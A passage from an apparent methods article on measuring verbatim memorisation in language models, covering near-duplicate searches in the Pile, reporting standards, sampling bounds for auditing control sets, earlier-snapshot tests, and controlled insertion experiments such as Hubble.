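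The team then removed near-duplicates with a 5-gram Jaccard similarity above 0.8 and trained again, this time setting the threshold for a 5% error rate. Absent articles still passed 92% of the time when the remaining near-duplicates had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of the time when it was 0.7 to 0.8. In a 100-token passage, a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to about four to six well-spaced token replacements. Paraphrases had much less effect, with an error rate of 10%.

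These percentages don't carry over to the Pile, because fine-tuning on a small collection leaves a stronger trace than one pass over a huge corpus. They also measure familiarity rather than recitation. But they are a good reason to search beyond the 0.8 limit and to state the limit with every near-duplicate count.

### What to report

For the library notice, a full report would look like this:

| Item | Entry | Is it a lower bound? |
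|---|---|---|
| Tool and index | Infini-gram, v4_piletrain_llama (standard Pile, 383.3 billion tokens) | |
| Tokeniser | Llama 2 | |
| Sequence length | 32 tokens | |
| Exact count | 2 | No, for this exact run of tokens |
| Count with formatting variants | 3 | Yes, other variants may exist |
| Near-duplicates | 94, within two token edits | Not within two edits, but yes for looser copies |
| Template copies | About 560, from a sample of 60 out of 590 matches | An estimate, which leaves out notices with a reworded ending |

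The index name matters because Infini-gram's public service also has two indexes of the Pile's validation set, whose names differ from this one by only a few letters.

The memorised group needs the same search with the same limits, and whoever reads the matching documents should ideally not know which group a sequence belongs to. The report should also give the number of sequences each group lost. If most of the memorised group fails the check, the researcher can match the groups on number of template copies instead of excluding sequences. The library notice would then be a reasonable control for a memorised sequence whose template also has around 560 copies.

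### Auditing a finished control set

Someone who receives a large control set from another study may not have time to run all seven steps on every sequence, but can check a random sample. Suppose that a share p of the set has hidden copies. The chance that n randomly chosen sequences include none of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

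The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 32 checked sequences are all clean, up to about 9% of the set could have hidden copies. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean checks. If one of the 32 has hidden copies, the bound rises to 14%, and removing that sequence doesn't affect the unchecked ones.

If the control group has only 32 sequences, as in the study by Eichin and colleagues, checking them all leaves no sampling error for that group. The 9% then applies to the larger pool the sequences came from.

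The effect of the 9% depends on the number of copies. If 9% of the controls had 200 hidden copies each and the rest had none, the geometric mean for the group would rise from 1 copy to 1.6. That is small compared with the gaps that selection can create in the memorised group, so the memorised group deserves more of the checking time.

The bound covers only copies that the search can detect. If the search detects half the sequences that have hidden copies, the bound after 32 clean checks is about 18% instead of 9%. A researcher can estimate this detection rate by running the search on sequences already known to have altered copies.

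A random sample can easily miss a few bad controls, so it's worth also reading the ones the model predicts best. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* describes this kind of check. Its controls were texts from after a model's training cutoff, chosen so that the model couldn't have memorised them. But one of them, the novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. In a separate test with 5,000 recent Wikipedia passages, the only apparent false positive at 50 tokens also turned out to be older text.

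The team used the controls to decide how high a probability must be to count as evidence of memorisation. A contaminated control can only raise that threshold, which makes their claims more cautious. Contamination wouldn't necessarily make a comparison of internal measurements more cautious. Checking the best-predicted controls can't replace checking the random sample, because the 3/n rule doesn't apply to sequences chosen this way.

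### Testing an earlier snapshot

The remaining checks don't depend on finding every copy in the corpus. One is to test each memorised sequence on an earlier snapshot of the model, as in the liver enzyme example. The researcher finds the step at which the sequence first appears in Pythia's training files, takes the last snapshot before that step, and gives it the usual prompt. If this snapshot already completes the sequence, the sequence doesn't belong in a group of rare memorised text.

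Requiring an exact match is too strict. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues report that earlier snapshots sometimes produced a close variant of the text. Such a variant suggests that the model had learned from other versions, so the researcher should record the edit distance.

The test is most useful for sequences with a single copy. If a sequence has five copies at random points in training, the first comes on average a sixth of the way through. A snapshot from before then is much weaker than a later one, so its failure to complete the text is little evidence of what the later one could have done without the copies.

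Usually no snapshot can complete a control sequence, so testing earlier snapshots rarely helps to check one. But if an earlier snapshot can complete a control that the final model can't, the model may have learned the sequence and then forgotten it, which makes it a poor example of text the model never memorised.

### Inserting sequences with a known number of copies

The other check is to insert new sequences into the training data, choosing at random how often each one appears. Huang and colleagues did this on a small scale with Pythia. The main public example is *Hubble*, a set of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard version and a version with inserted text, making eight core models.

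The inserted text includes book passages, invented biographies and test questions. The team randomly assigned most items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The roughly 818,000 insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The team placed each copy between two existing documents and made sure no copy was split between two training sequences.

They also used infini-gram to remove documents that already contained the passages. For passages longer than 40 tokens, they searched for runs half as long as the passage, starting at every quarter of its length. This removed 7,540 documents. The search would have missed a copy with two changes, one in the second quarter and one in the second half, because every run includes at least one of those places. Random assignment limits the effect of leftover copies, because passages that have them are equally likely to end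 up in any group and so don't make one group systematically more familiar than another.

The table shows how well the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens distinguished inserted items from similar items that the team left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions (MMLU) |
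|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores seem to conflict with Nik Khah's finding that loss barely depends on the number of copies when there are fewer than about 1,000. But Nik Khah tested single sentences, while the book passages here have 1,000 characters, so a small advantage has many more tokens in which to appear. OLMo-2 1B was also trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble models.

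The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so a count of 16 in the Pile isn't equivalent to a count of 16 in a corpus ten times the size. Timing also mattered. The final model hadn't memorised the copies when they all came in the first quarter of training, but it could recite more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Two groups with equal counts can therefore still differ if one group's copies came later.

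The number of copies needed to see an effect also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, repeating Wikipedia passages had a clear effect on loss at 4 copies, but on word-for-word recitation only at 16. *Hubble* reports higher accuracy on some sets of test questions after a single copy.

The biographies provide a controlled example of the library notice's problem. They all come from one template with slots for details such as birthplace and university. The models trained with inserted text assigned a higher probability than the standard models did, even to biographies that the team had left out of the training data, because they had learned the template from the other biographies.

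Even a careful team can insert text that the corpus already contains in another form. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to screen for this. The team scored excerpts from Project Gutenberg books with a model trained only on the main web corpus, then discarded duplicates and excerpts that the model had apparently memorised. They sorted the rest into 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts, with 1 to 128 exposures, and balanced the groups by how predictable the excerpts were beforehand.

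Inserting text a known number of times can show how repetition affects an average passage, but not how many copies a natural passage has. Most inserted copies are also identical and separate from the documents around them, while people quote natural text in part, edit it, discuss it and fill in templates with new details. Even a few thousand insertions are too few to rule out that a model memorises a rare passage from a single exposure.
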